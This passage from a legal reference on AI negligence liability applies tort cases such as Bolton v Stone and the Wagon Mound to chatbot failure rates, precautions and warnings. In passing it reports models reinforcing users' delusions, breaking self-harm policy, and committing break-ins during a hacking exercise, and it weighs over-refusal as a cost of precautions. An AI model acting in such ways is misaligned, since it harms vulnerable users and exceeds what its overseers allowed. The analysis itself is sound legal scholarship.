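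The total risk is the better figure when the missing precaution, such as another round of training, would have changed the model for everyone. The risk to an individual or a recognisable group is better when the precaution would have applied only to certain users. Either way, the court has to count the cost of the precaution over the same people as the risk.

A claimant might argue that a developer intended an injury if it was practically certain that its model would injure somebody. This matters because intentional wrongs carry different rules and often heavier damages. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats people as intending a result that they know is substantially certain to follow. But its commentary limits this to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small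 group in a particular place. A railway company that is sure its trains will injure people over the years therefore does not intend those injuries.

A developer that expects 10 injuries among a million strangers is in much the same position as the railway, so the claimant still has to prove negligence. The statistical certainty does help the claimant, because the developer can hardly argue that injuries of that kind were unforeseeable. The claimant might have a stronger argument for intent if staff knew that the model was driving one identified user towards serious harm and let it continue.

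### How the description changes the probability

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has chest pain and thinks it is indigestion. The chatbot agrees, he goes to bed, and he has a heart attack. The table lists four accurate descriptions of what the chatbot did, with an invented rate for each.

| Description | Rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| It said something false | 2,000 |
| It gave false reassurance about a symptom | 20 |
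| It told someone with a heart attack that the pain was indigestion | 0.1 |
| It told this man, that evening, that his pain was indigestion | Once ever |

The event is the same in every row, but the probability falls from one in 50 to almost nothing. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the specific chain of events.

Either side can also cheat by changing the description of the failure halfway through the calculation. A claimant might multiply the rate of all false statements by the loss from a heart attack, although most false statements harm nobody. A company might count only this man's exact words and leave out everyone who described the same pain differently.

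One way to choose the level of generality is to look at the precaution the claimant says was missing. If the claimant says the company should have trained the model to send people with chest pain to a doctor, the relevant event is bad advice about chest pain, in any wording and to any user. That training would have protected all of those users, so all of their expected injuries count in its favour.

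### What Abungu, Weil and Herbosch propose

These three legal scholars want courts to describe AI harms broadly, but at different stages of a negligence claim. Herbosch argues that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the category of harm, such as a wrong analysis or a car crash, and not the precise harm. Part of the argument is that current AI systems do specific tasks, so the kinds of harm they cause are easy to identify. That is true of a tool that reads scans, but much less true of a general-purpose agent that might both edit spreadsheets and book a patient's surgery. Herbosch has since argued, in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), that agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume.

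Gabriel Weil focuses on proximate cause. According to Abungu, he proposes that courts hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a longer article, Weil acknowledges that his recommendations are much more controversial than his account of existing law.

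Abungu proposes changing how courts decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, which varies widely among American states. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, while New York considers whether the harm was foreseeable on the particular facts. Abungu imagines a hospital whose AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated that scheduling error, and might win before a jury heard the case. Abungu would have courts deciding duty treat any personal injury from the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of an autonomous agent as foreseeable. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.

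Abungu would not change the breach analysis, because courts deciding breach already consider the range of danger rather than the exact injury. In an example borrowed from another scholar, two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both were equally careless. In a claim against an AI developer, the broad category would get the claim past the duty stage but would not supply a probability, so the jury would still need a rate for something much narrower than "malfunction".

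Developers often respond to claims like these by saying that they cannot know how their system reached a harmful decision, according to Lior (2024) in *Holding AI Accountable*. Abungu replies that developers chose designs that are hard to interpret because those designs perform better, so they should not benefit from the resulting uncertainty. This is only partly convincing, since Abungu accepts that simpler designs are often less accurate, and a simple decision tree could not replace a chatbot at all. Measured failure rates provide a better reply, because a developer can know that its model reinforces delusions about five times in 100,000 turns without knowing why.

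### The foreseeability paradox

However, someone has to measure the failure rate first. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour because they expect a system that sounds human to act like a human. Rane also argues that developers could learn to predict much of this behaviour but have little incentive to investigate it.

Rane's main example is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. The car may have failed to allow for jaywalkers in general, or, Rane suggests, its training data might have lacked red-headed jaywalkers. If a court accepts the narrower description, the company can say it had no way of knowing about the problem, and it can say this more easily if it has done less testing.

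Rane would have courts presume that AI behaviour is "foreseeably unforeseeable". A company could rebut the presumption by publishing thorough tests, preferably run by outsiders on a representative sample of real uses. Rane also says that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no such testing, which is wrong now that OpenAI and Anthropic publish failure rates. Companies still have a reason not to publish, because a company that publishes a rate gives claimants proof that it knew of the risk, though under Rane's presumption staying silent would be risky too.

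Rane also suggests that publishing such data should reduce a company's responsibility, because it helps people foresee the danger. That argument may work for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but it fits poorly for someone in a manic episode, who is unlikely to read a system card.

### The defence reply

Defendants can object that a description as broad as "an AI system might malfunction and hurt someone" makes every injury by an AI system foreseeable. The scholars Esper and Keating argue that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make people more careful, since nobody can guard against something they can't anticipate.

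Abungu answers that the proposal covers only personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents, and that a finding of duty doesn't guarantee liability. A claim can still fail at proximate cause if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable. This addresses the fear of automatic liability but not the expense of going to trial, because a broad duty makes it harder for a company to get a weak claim dismissed early. Abungu would accept that expense. Abungu reports that Kentucky abandoned its fact-by-fact approach to duty largely because judges were ending too many cases before trial.

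The objection has more force at breach, where the jury must decide what the developer should have done differently. An engineer can't test for or fix a "malfunction" in general, but can count the cases where a model "reinforces a user's delusion" and train against them. That category is still broad enough to cover victims and wordings that nobody anticipated. The categories that developers already measure are therefore a sensible place for a court to start. But a court can't limit itself to them, because developers choose them, and a company should not be able to make a harm unforeseeable by leaving it off its list. Anthropic, for example, had no test for break-ins during an impossible hacking exercise until after its models had committed them.

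## Weighing a small probability against severity and the cost of precaution

Once a court has estimated the chance of an injury, it must still decide whether a reasonable developer would have taken precautions against it. Courts faced this question long before AI models existed, and several leading cases concern very unlikely accidents. Judges have disagreed about whether a risk can be too small to matter.

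### The barge and the cricket ball

In *Carroll Towing*, the barge case behind the Hand formula, the Second Circuit thought careless work on the moorings was well within reasonable expectation, so the risk was not especially small. The barge owner had to bear only a third of the losses from the sinking, while the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug each owed a third.

The probability of harm was much lower in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), which the House of Lords decided. In August 1947 a batsman hit a cricket ball out of a ground near Manchester, and it struck Bessie Stone outside her house, nearly 100 yards away. The ball had cleared a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. Two people who had been members of the club for over 30 years called the hit altogether exceptional. Lord Porter thought the evidence proved that balls had been hit into the road about six times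 in 38 years.

Stone argued that one earlier hit was enough, because it warned the club that a ball might reach the road and injure someone. The House of Lords rejected her claim. Lord Porter held that an injury must be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it, not just remotely possible. Otherwise nobody could safely drive a car or fly an aeroplane. Lord Reid added that a court should consider how serious the injury might be, but not how hard it would be to prevent. He said that if a club can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't play there.

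English courts still rely on the case. *Liability for Accident in Public Park* (Goudie, 2020) describes a decision that a London council had no duty to warn people on a park path about a cricket match beside it. The court had to consider how likely an accident was as well as whether it was foreseeable.

An AI developer might compare its failures to those six hits. If the club played 20 matches a year with 600 balls bowled in each (invented figures), about one ball in 76,000 reached the road. GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's self-harm policy in about one ChatGPT turn in 27,000, which is less than three times as often. At 12,000 balls a year, the club could expect one ball in the road about every six years. But a popular chatbot may write billions of replies, and at GPT-5.4's rate it would fail about 37,000 times in every billion.

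### A one-eyed mechanic and an oil spill

The House of Lords considered the severity of harm in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), five months before *Bolton*. Edward Paris worked in a council garage and was practically blind in one eye from a wartime injury. In May 1947 he struck a bolt with a steel hammer, and a piece of metal flew off and blinded his other eye. The council had not given him goggles. One witness had visited repair shops for 37 years and had never seen a mechanic wear them for such work.

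The Court of Appeal had decided that an employer must consider a greater chance of injury, but not the chance that an injury would be more serious. The House of Lords disagreed and found the council negligent. Even Lord Simonds, who would have ruled for the council, accepted that the severity of the injury is relevant.

Paris had sight in only one eye, so he stood to lose all his sight if metal hit it, though metal was no more likely to hit his eye than a colleague's. The same reasoning applies to a model that misstates drug doses equally often for every patient. A clinic that uses it for people with failing kidneys has to take more care than a clinic whose patients could tolerate the wrong dose.

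The Privy Council added the cost of precaution to the analysis in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966). The case arose from the same Sydney Harbour spill as the Morts Dock case on remoteness. Furnace oil leaked from a ship because someone had left a valve open. Sparks from welding set fire to debris in the oil, and the fire destroyed boats and a wharf. *The Wagon Mound No.2*, a case summary, says the ship's engineer ought to have known that such oil could burn on water, though only in very exceptional circumstances.

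The shipowners lost anyway. Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person neglects a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. Extracts in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* show that the shipowners had no such reason, because discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money. The burden of precaution (B) was therefore negative, and even a minute probability of harm (P) was enough to establish negligence.

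Lord Reid's two judgments are roughly consistent. Under them, people may ignore a far-fetched risk. They should weigh a small but real risk against the cost of removing it. If the risk is substantial, they must remove it or give up the activity, whatever the cost. Under Hand's formula, however, a high enough cost of precaution (B) can justify leaving even a substantial risk in place.

### Two Australian accidents in shallow water

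The Australian courts moved closer to Hand's approach. Lawlife's summary of *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980) describes a water-skier who took a sign reading "deep water" to mean the water in front of it was deep. An accident there left him quadriplegic. The High Court voted four to one to uphold a jury's verdict against the council.

Justice Mason set out a two-stage test. First, the court asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk of injury. Any risk that is not "far-fetched or fanciful" passes, even if the injury is extremely unlikely. Second, the court decides what a reasonable person would have done about the risk, weighing the size and probability of the harm against the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of a precaution and the defendant's other responsibilities. Almost every risk passes the first stage, so a claim like this usually depends on the second.

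The second stage can be hard to satisfy, as the High Court of Australia's decision in *Roads and Traffic Authority of NSW v Dederer* (2007) shows. A 14-year-old had dived from a bridge into an estuary, hit the bottom and become partially paraplegic. Young people had jumped from the bridge for decades, despite signs forbidding diving, and nobody had reported an injury. The lower courts held the road authority liable, largely because so many people ignored the signs. The High Court reversed them by three to two.

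Justice Gummow found that the lower courts had confused the frequency of jumping with the probability of injury. A claimant who offers a model's raw failure rate as P makes the same mistake. Gummow also warned against hindsight. If a court compares the cost of one sign at the place of an accident with the catastrophe that happened there, the sign will nearly always seem worth its cost, but the authority had to decide before anyone knew where the accident would be.

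Gummow's treatment of the probability is less convincing. The risk of each dive was low, but a fence would have affected every dive for years. The bridge had stood for 39 years without a reported injury before the accident, which by the rule of three is compatible with an annual risk of up to about 8%. Even at 1% a year, with a loss of $5 million per injury, the expected loss over 20 years would be $1 million. The proposed fencing cost about $150,000, so on these partly invented figures it would have been worthwhile if it prevented at least 15% of the injuries. The better reason for rejecting the fence was a council engineer's testimony that similar fencing had not stopped people jumping from a nearby bridge.

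A claimant suing an AI developer gains little from showing that another safety filter was cheap unless there is also evidence that the filter would have reduced the injuries.

### "Not insignificant"

In 2002 New South Wales raised the threshold for negligence slightly. Under the *Civil Liability Amendment (Personal Responsibility) Act 2002*, a person is negligent in failing to take a precaution only if the risk was foreseeable and "not insignificant", and a reasonable person in their position would have taken the precaution. To decide what a reasonable person would have done, the court considers the probability and seriousness of the harm, the burden of the precaution and the social usefulness of the activity. Victoria and Queensland use the same "not insignificant" wording.

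Mondaq's *Nature of duty of care owed by occupiers of domestic premises*, a note on a 2010 case about a boy who fell from a bunk bed, calls the "not insignificant" test "slightly more demanding" than Justice Mason's. Probability alone won't show whether a risk meets the test, because the court also considers whether serious harm could result, as Stacklaw's *Garzo v Liverpool/Campbelltown Christian School* explains. A one-in-a-million chance of a fatal drug dose may therefore meet it, though the same chance of a misspelled name surely would not.

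The American Restatement (Third) of Torts sets no minimum likelihood of harm for negligence, though a very low likelihood counts against liability. Section 3 defines negligence as a lack of reasonable care under all the circumstances. The primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk.

### One failure in a million uses

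*Bolton* is the usual example of a threshold, which lets people ignore any risk below a certain size. The Hand formula and the Restatement use a sliding scale with no minimum, so a smaller risk justifies only a cheaper precaution. The Australian statutes apply a low threshold first, then a sliding scale.

Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, each failure costs someone $10,000, and people use the model a billion times a year. That makes 1,000 failures and $10 million of losses a year, or one cent per use. The table shows whether the company must take a precaution that would prevent all the failures under Lord Reid's strict version of the threshold, in which cost stops mattering once a risk is substantial. It is based on the assumption that a court would call a one-in-a-million risk trivial but a risk of 1,000 failures a year substantial.

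| Approach | Precaution costs $1 million a year | Precaution costs $30 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, risk measured per use | No | No |
| Threshold, risk measured per year | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding scale, measured either way | Yes | No |

The threshold gives opposite results depending on the denominator. Under the sliding scale, the result for a given precaution stays the same, because changing the denominator changes both sides of the comparison by the same factor. A court that applies a threshold to an AI model must therefore decide whose risk it is measuring before it can call the risk small.

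The Australian test refers to a reasonable person in the defendant's position. This suggests counting all 1,000 failures, because a developer is in a position to see them all. If the risk is "not insignificant" on that basis, the court weighs it and reaches the same results as the sliding scale.

Thresholds are useful in practice because nobody can investigate every remote danger. A volunteer cricket committee, for example, wouldn't have the time. A developer whose software already sorts conversations by type of failure can consider one more danger with much less effort. The sliding scale can also account for the effort of investigation by counting it as part of B.

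### A worked calculation

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot causes one death per 10 million conversations and holds a billion conversations a year. Each death counts as a $10 million loss. A precaution costing $50 million a year would halve the risk.

| | Per year | Per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $1.00 |
| Loss prevented by the precaution | $500 million | $0.50 |
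| Cost of the precaution | $50 million | $0.05 |

Either way, the precaution prevents ten times as much loss as it costs, so leaving it out would be negligent under the Hand formula. The calculation should compare the precaution's cost with the loss it prevents, not with the whole expected loss. If the expected loss were $1 billion, a precaution that cost $700 million and halved the risk would cost less than that total but prevent only $500 million of it.

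Comparing cost and benefit is misleading when they have different denominators. The company might compare its total cost of $50 million with the expected saving of 50 cents for the user who died. The user's family might compare the cost of five cents per user with the $10 million loss from the death, which is the hindsight error that Justice Gummow described. A court can avoid both errors by comparing total cost with total benefit for the same users over the same period.

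A developer is also not negligent merely because it skipped a precaution it could afford. An Australian court may not turn a duty of reasonable care into a duty to avoid every risk by all reasonably affordable means, according to a note on failed lighting published by Mondaq. Even if a very rich developer could afford the $700 million precaution, that would not make it worth the cost.

### Where the answer flips

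The precaution breaks even when the loss it prevents equals its cost. If *N* is the number of conversations, *e* the share of deaths the precaution prevents and *p* the chance of a death per conversation, the break-even rate is

*p* = B / (*N* × L × *e*)

The break-even rate here is $50 million / (1 billion × $10 million × 0.5), or one death per 100 million conversations. The assumed rate is ten times higher, so it could be too high by a factor of nearly ten without changing the answer.

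But researchers measure failures, not deaths. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a death, the assumed death rate corresponds to 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, and the break-even point to 1 failure per 100,000.

| Failures per 100,000 conversations | Deaths per year | Loss prevented per year | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (an elicited test rate of 10%) | 100,000 | $500 billion | Yes |
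| 100 | 1,000 | $5 billion | Yes |
| 10 | 100 | $500 million | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | $50 million | Break-even |
| 0.1 | 1 | $5 million | No |

The top row uses an elicited test rate as if it were the deployment rate. The result is 100,000 predicted deaths a year from one product, which people would have noticed. Even so, if the true deployment rate is 10 per 100,000, the error doesn't change whether the company should have paid for this precaution. The error would matter for a precaution costing $5 billion, because the break-even rate would rise to 100 per 100,000, which is between the test rate and the deployment rate.

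Lawyers can therefore avoid some argument by finding the break-even rate first. If both sides' estimates are above it, or both are below it, they don't need to settle which estimate is right.

Often only a test rate will be available. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of difficult prompts with ChatGPT traffic, the nonzero test rates were about 60 to 1,200 times the production rates. If those ratios applied here, a test rate of 1% could mean anywhere from about 0.8 to 17 failures per 100,000 conversations in production. The $50 million precaution would be clearly worthwhile at 17 but not quite worthwhile at 0.8. A test rate of zero wouldn't settle the matter either. GPT-5.4 had no failures in the test on non-violent crime, but its failure rate in ChatGPT was well above this break-even point.

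The chance that a failure leads to a death matters just as much. If it were one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the break-even point would rise to 10 failures per 100,000. That equals the assumed failure rate, so the company could plausibly defend either decision.

### What a precaution really costs

The $50 million covers only engineers, computers and reviewers. Hand also counted the bargee's lost freedom to go ashore as part of the burden of precaution, and for an AI model the largest part of that burden may fall on its users.

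A precaution can also cause *over-refusal*, which means declining harmless requests. Suppose the precaution is a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of conversations, or 10 million, each of which would have been worth $20 to the user. The lost value would be $200 million, bringing the filter's total cost to $250 million. That is still less than the $500 million it saves, so the filter would be worth having unless it wrongly blocked more than 2.25% of conversations.

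Refusals can also cause deaths. If one wrongly blocked conversation in a million would have persuaded someone to seek life-saving treatment, the 1% filter would cause 10 deaths a year, adding $100 million to its cost. A developer or claimant's expert who counts only the deaths caused by the model's answers will overestimate the benefit of refusing.

The answer may be a narrower precaution. If the company ran the filter only on the 2% of conversations that showed signs of danger, and wrongly blocked 1% of those, it would block 200,000 conversations at a cost of $4 million. The filter would miss any dangerous conversation that showed no such sign. The claimant can choose which missing precaution to complain about, and a targeted one is usually easier to defend than a general demand for more caution.

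*Lost usefulness* is harder to value in money because the loss is spread thinly over many tasks. Anthropic had to choose between the two versions of Claude Mythos 5 described earlier, and released the more usable one. It was reasonable to consider usefulness, but a court would want to know how much the omitted safety exercises reduced it and whether Anthropic could have recovered the loss some other way.

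Delay can count on either side. If a safety test holds back a new model for a month, users lose only the difference between the new model and the old one. If the new model is worth 10 cents more per conversation, a month's delay costs about $8 million. But if the old model causes deaths twice as often as the new one, keeping it for another month causes about eight extra deaths. A company that argues this should have measured both models.

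A company might count the customers it would lose to a faster rival as part of the cost of precaution. Including that loss is doubtful, because the rival gains most of it. Counting it in full would also let competing companies use one another's carelessness to excuse their own.

### The rights objection

In the worked example, 50 people still die each year after the company has taken the precaution. If no further precaution is worth its cost, their families get no damages in negligence. Critics who think negligence law protects individual rights object that a company should not be able to justify killing one person by adding up small conveniences for millions of others. Lord Reid's refusal to consider cost once a risk is substantial fits that view much better than the Hand formula does.

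Lord Porter's point about cars and aeroplanes is a good reply to the strongest version of this objection, because a right to be free of all risk would forbid most of ordinary life. Strict limits on chatbots also harm people, such as patients who go without treatment because a chatbot refused to help.

The reply is weaker when one group benefits and another bears the risk. Most users might enjoy a warm, agreeable chatbot, while a small group prone to delusions suffers nearly all the injuries. Adding everyone's enjoyment to B would let the majority's enjoyment outweigh those injuries. A court could reasonably give that enjoyment little weight when the injuries are grave, even though a strict sum would count all of it.

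Some critics would prefer strict liability, under which the company would pay for the remaining 50 deaths whether or not it was careless. A court would not have to find the risk unreasonable.

### When nobody knows P

Another objection is that the formula looks exact only because its inputs are made up. The chain of guesses earlier in this reference gave a range of 0.1 to about 500 injuries per billion turns. If deaths per billion conversations were equally uncertain, the range would include the worked example's break-even point of 10 per billion.

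However, a risk that is probably negligible can still justify a precaution if the developer is uncertain about it. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the model causes 0.1 deaths per billion conversations and a 10% chance that it causes 500. The average, weighted by likelihood, is about 50 deaths a year. Halving that would prevent about $250 million in expected harm, five times the cost of the precaution. A reasonable developer would therefore take the precaution, even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

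Such a developer also has good reason to investigate. A study that could show which rate was true would be worth up to about $45 million, because the company could skip the precaution if it turned out to be useless, which is likely. Failing to measure can then be careless in itself, particularly when the company already has the records.

That reasoning needs some basis for the 10%. If the claimant's expert chose it to reach the result the claimant wanted, the calculation adds nothing. A court may then do better to reason without figures, as Hand did, and say that the risk was small, the injury grave and the precaution cheap. The arithmetic is most useful for checking whether that conclusion would hold under a different estimate.

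### When the loss is enormous

The probability is harder to establish when the loss, L, is catastrophic. Suppose a model might help cause a disaster that kills a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life. A precaution that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were more than one in 100,000 a year. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 years without a disaster to show that the chance was below that level.

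Direct experience can't supply such a probability. A claimant could therefore justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough loss, and a developer could dismiss the danger on equally little evidence. Justice Mason's test limits the claimant's argument somewhat, because it excludes far-fetched risks. Testing the model can supply some of the missing evidence. If it provides dangerous help in half of realistic trials, what remains uncertain is how often someone capable would ask and whether they would succeed. Both are hard to estimate, but the parties can offer evidence about them.

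The formula also assumes that the defendant could pay for all the harm. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, even in a $10 trillion disaster. It would find the $50 million precaution worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were above one in 5,000 a year, which is 20 times the chance that would justify the precaution for society.

Gabriel Weil proposes to address this gap by letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the conduct also risked a disaster too large to insure. The company would then pay for part of the larger risk while it still had the money. The court would still need an estimate of that risk to decide how much to award.

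## When a failure is rare but well documented

A claimant may have records of many earlier incidents. These can prove that the developer knew about the failure, or should have, and may give a more precise failure rate, but a well-documented failure can still be rare. The developer can no longer call the failure unforeseeable, but it can still argue that running the risk was reasonable. The cricket club in *Bolton v Stone* won even though it knew that balls sometimes reached the road.

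Suppose model A has failed once in a million uses and model B has failed 100 times in 100 million. B has a hundred times as many reports but the same observed rate. Its true rate is less uncertain, probably between 0.8 and 1.2 per million, while A's single failure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million. A cautious developer would therefore have more reason to worry about A, even though it has fewer reports.

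Courts have dealt with this problem for decades in cases about vaccines, surgery and cosmetics.

### One vaccine, before and after the risk was known

In 1962 Wyeth Laboratories began selling Type III of the Sabin oral polio vaccine, which contains weakened live virus. Researchers had already tested the Sabin vaccine on between 700,000 and one million people. By the rule of three, even if a million people had taken it and none had developed polio, the risk could still be three per million.

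That September, the US Surgeon General reported a risk of less than one case per million doses, mostly among adults, and his advisers recommended giving Type III mainly to children. Nobody had warned Glynn Davis, who was 39, of the risk when he took it at a mass clinic in Montana the following March. Within 30 days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down.

In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeal court held that Wyeth had no duty to warn when it launched the vaccine in 1962, because nobody could then foresee the danger, but did have one by the time Davis took it in 1963. The vaccine had become no more dangerous in that time, but the danger had become known.

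Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million is not unreasonable. Judge Merrill rejected this "purely statistical" approach. He held that a manufacturer must warn when the harm's severity and probability, weighed against the drug's purpose, leave the person with a real choice. He thought Davis had such a choice, because the predicted risk of catching polio naturally was 0.9 per million for people over 20, about the same as the risk from the vaccine.

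Friedman criticises that comparison in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?* The natural risk was annual, while the vaccine risk was per dose. Over 30 years at the same rate, the natural risk would add up to about 27 per million. But the vaccine figure covered all ages, and the risk to adults was higher. The two risks were probably not equal, though Davis still had a decision to make.

Six years later, in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Judge Wisdom upheld a $200,000 verdict for Anita Reyes, who was eight months old when the vaccine paralysed her. He gave no rate per dose and called the danger "statistically miniscule". He held that Wyeth was right to sell the vaccine but should have made sure that parents heard about the danger. Anita's parents could have chosen the older Salk vaccine, which contains killed virus.

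Wisdom also wrote in his opinion that in January 1961, more than a year before Type III went on sale, a federal subcommittee had expressed concern that live vaccine virus might become dangerous again. This complicates the earlier decision, since the parties can dispute when a risk became "known" as well as how large it was.

Both vaccine cases applied strict liability, but they are still useful in negligence cases because the duty to warn depended on what the manufacturer knew or could have known.

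A risk can also be common but undocumented. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2001) considered latex gloves containing a substance that caused allergic reactions in 5% to 17% of users. The link was essentially unknown when the manufacturer made the gloves, so the claimant did not argue that she should have been warned. She relied on strict liability instead. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals (2000) had accepted that a product can be defective if it is unreasonably dangerous to a "not-insignificant percentage" of users. The manufacturer would have had a good answer to a negligence claim despite the high rate of reactions.

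### What patients are entitled to know

The surgeon in *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) operated with proper skill on Maree Whitaker's right eye, which had been almost blind since childhood. The operation caused sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye, and she lost her sight in that eye too. This complication occurred in about one in 14,000 such operations, and slightly more often after an earlier injury like hers. The surgeon said it had not occurred to him to mention the risk.

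The High Court of Australia found the surgeon negligent. It held that a doctor must warn of any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Whitaker had questioned the surgeon "incessantly" about complications and had asked whether something could cover her good eye during the operation.

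The UK Supreme Court adopted much the same test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a case about a common, documented risk. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, and diabetic mothers have a 9% to 10% chance that the baby's shoulders will stick during birth. Her doctor did not mention this risk because she thought that grave injury to the baby was very unlikely and that any woman told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. Montgomery's son was deprived of oxygen during the birth and has cerebral palsy.

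Lords Kerr and Reed focused on the 9% to 10% chance of the emergency itself, which was dangerous for the mother too, whereas the Scottish courts had focused on the small chance of grave injury. They added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because that also depends on the nature of the risk, its effect on the patient's life, and the alternatives and their risks.

Even this careful judgment is unclear about which births its risk figure covers. It first puts the risk of a serious nerve injury at 0.2% of births in which the baby's shoulders get stuck, but later gives it as about 1 in 500 without repeating that condition. If the 0.2% applies only to those births, a diabetic mother's risk before labour would be about 1 in 5,000. This tenfold difference would not have changed the result here, but it might in a closer case.

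### The allergy cases and the "substantial number" rule

Courts have been less generous to people with allergies. In *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink Products Corp* (1964), a 19-year-old woman developed a severe but temporary rash from aluminium sulphate in a spray deodorant. The New York Appellate Division held that a manufacturer has to warn only if it can foresee that a "substantial number" of people may be allergic, and has no duty to warn a "microscopic fraction" of users.

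According to Past Paper Hero's *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink Prods. Corp*, a summary for law students, there were four complaints on about 600,000 sales, or about one per 150,000, and the court reversed the judgment in the plaintiff's favour. With only four complaints, the true complaint rate could be anywhere from about one in 60,000 to one in 550,000. The rate of reactions could be much higher, because many people with a mild rash will throw the can away without complaining.

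The New York Appellate Division's *Hafner v. Guerlain, Inc* (1970) followed the same approach for a perfume with 25 complaints on some 270,000 sales.

An earlier federal decision, *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957), was more sympathetic to the injured user. Florence Wright developed severe dermatitis from Arrid, another deodorant, which had drawn 373 complaints on more than 82 million jars over four years. The trial judge dismissed her claim because injuries were so rare. Judge Waterman sent the case back. He thought the manufacturer did not have to change a formula that was safe for the overwhelming majority, but might have to warn the few people it could harm. He also thought the trial judge should have considered how grave the injury could be and how hard it would have been to put a warning on the label.

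The table puts these cases in order of frequency.

| Product or treatment | Reported risk | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth with diabetes | 9% to 10% | Obstetric emergency | Doctor should have warned |
| Perfume | 1 complaint in 10,800 sales | Discomfort | Complaints did not prove the perfume unfit |
| Eye surgery | 1 in 14,000 operations | Blindness | Surgeon should have warned |
| Spray deodorant | 1 complaint in 150,000 customers | Temporary rash | No duty to warn |
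| Arrid deodorant | 1 complaint in 220,000 jars | Severe, recurring dermatitis | Possible duty to warn |
| Polio vaccine, 1963 | Under 1 in a million doses | Paralysis | Manufacturer should have warned |

Severity explains these results much better than frequency does, since most people would want to hear about a tiny chance of paralysis but might not care about a tiny chance of a rash. The vaccine risk was the rarest in the table and needed a warning, while the more frequent complaints about the perfume did not help the claimant.

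Severity is only part of the explanation. The New York court relied partly on *Merrill v. Beaute Vues Corporation*, a case about home permanent-wave kits. A medical article had described a mother and daughter whose sight was permanently damaged after they used one, but Americans were buying about 55 million kits a year. Two reported cases are little documentation, and that may matter as much as the low rate.

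Judge Wisdom's other explanation was that people who don't know they have a rare allergy will assume the warning is for somebody else. The risk from the vaccine, by contrast, appeared to be the same for everyone who was not naturally immune, so they all had the same reason to pay attention. This is only partly convincing, because Wright could have learned from a label what her first rash meant. She had a mild rash in June, stopped using the deodorant, and suffered the severe reaction when she went back to the same jar in the autumn.

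### Why warning duties reach rarer risks

A manufacturer usually has to warn about risks that are much too small to require a redesign. This is mainly because changing a drug or a deodorant affects everyone who uses it, including the great majority who do well with it, while a warning takes only a few words.

Suppose a product causes a $10 million injury once in a million uses, an expected loss of $10 per use. A redesign would prevent every injury but make the product less effective, costing users $15 of benefit per use, so it is not worthwhile. A warning costs five cents per use and prevents only 2% of the injuries, by leading a few people to take more care or choose something else. It is worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss by 20 cents per use. The redesign would be worthwhile only if injuries happened more than about once in 670,000 uses, while the warning is worthwhile if they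 happen more than once in four million.

Warnings also let people choose, and this arithmetic does not include the value of that choice. Kerr and Reed thought a patient was entitled to refuse an operation that most people would accept, even for non-medical reasons.

In American product law, the Restatement (Third) treats a design as defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the risk (quoted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*). Drug makers had further protection from comment k, a note in the previous Restatement that excuses sellers of "unavoidably unsafe" products that come with proper warnings. For a time, comment k helped to block claims about the design of prescription drugs altogether (Henderson and Twerski, 2023, *Drug Design Liability*).

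The definition of an inadequate warning is vaguer. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, supports Henderson and Twerski's proposal that claimants should have to identify a reasonable alternative warning. This requirement would be useful in AI cases because writing a warning that would have changed what the claimant did is much harder than saying the company should have warned people.

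### When a warning is not enough

A long list of remote dangers can hide the important ones. Kerr and Reed said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding" a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature. An AI developer that listed every failure it had recorded would have the same problem.

Warnings can also frighten people away from something that would protect them. The American Academy of Pediatrics made this argument in the Reyes case, and a 1985 article in the magazine *Regulation* accused the judges in such cases of threatening public health. Judge Wisdom replied that comparing the small risk from the vaccine with the risk from natural polio need not terrify anyone. That is a good answer if the comparison is accurate, but the figures in Davis's case show that even a court can get it wrong.

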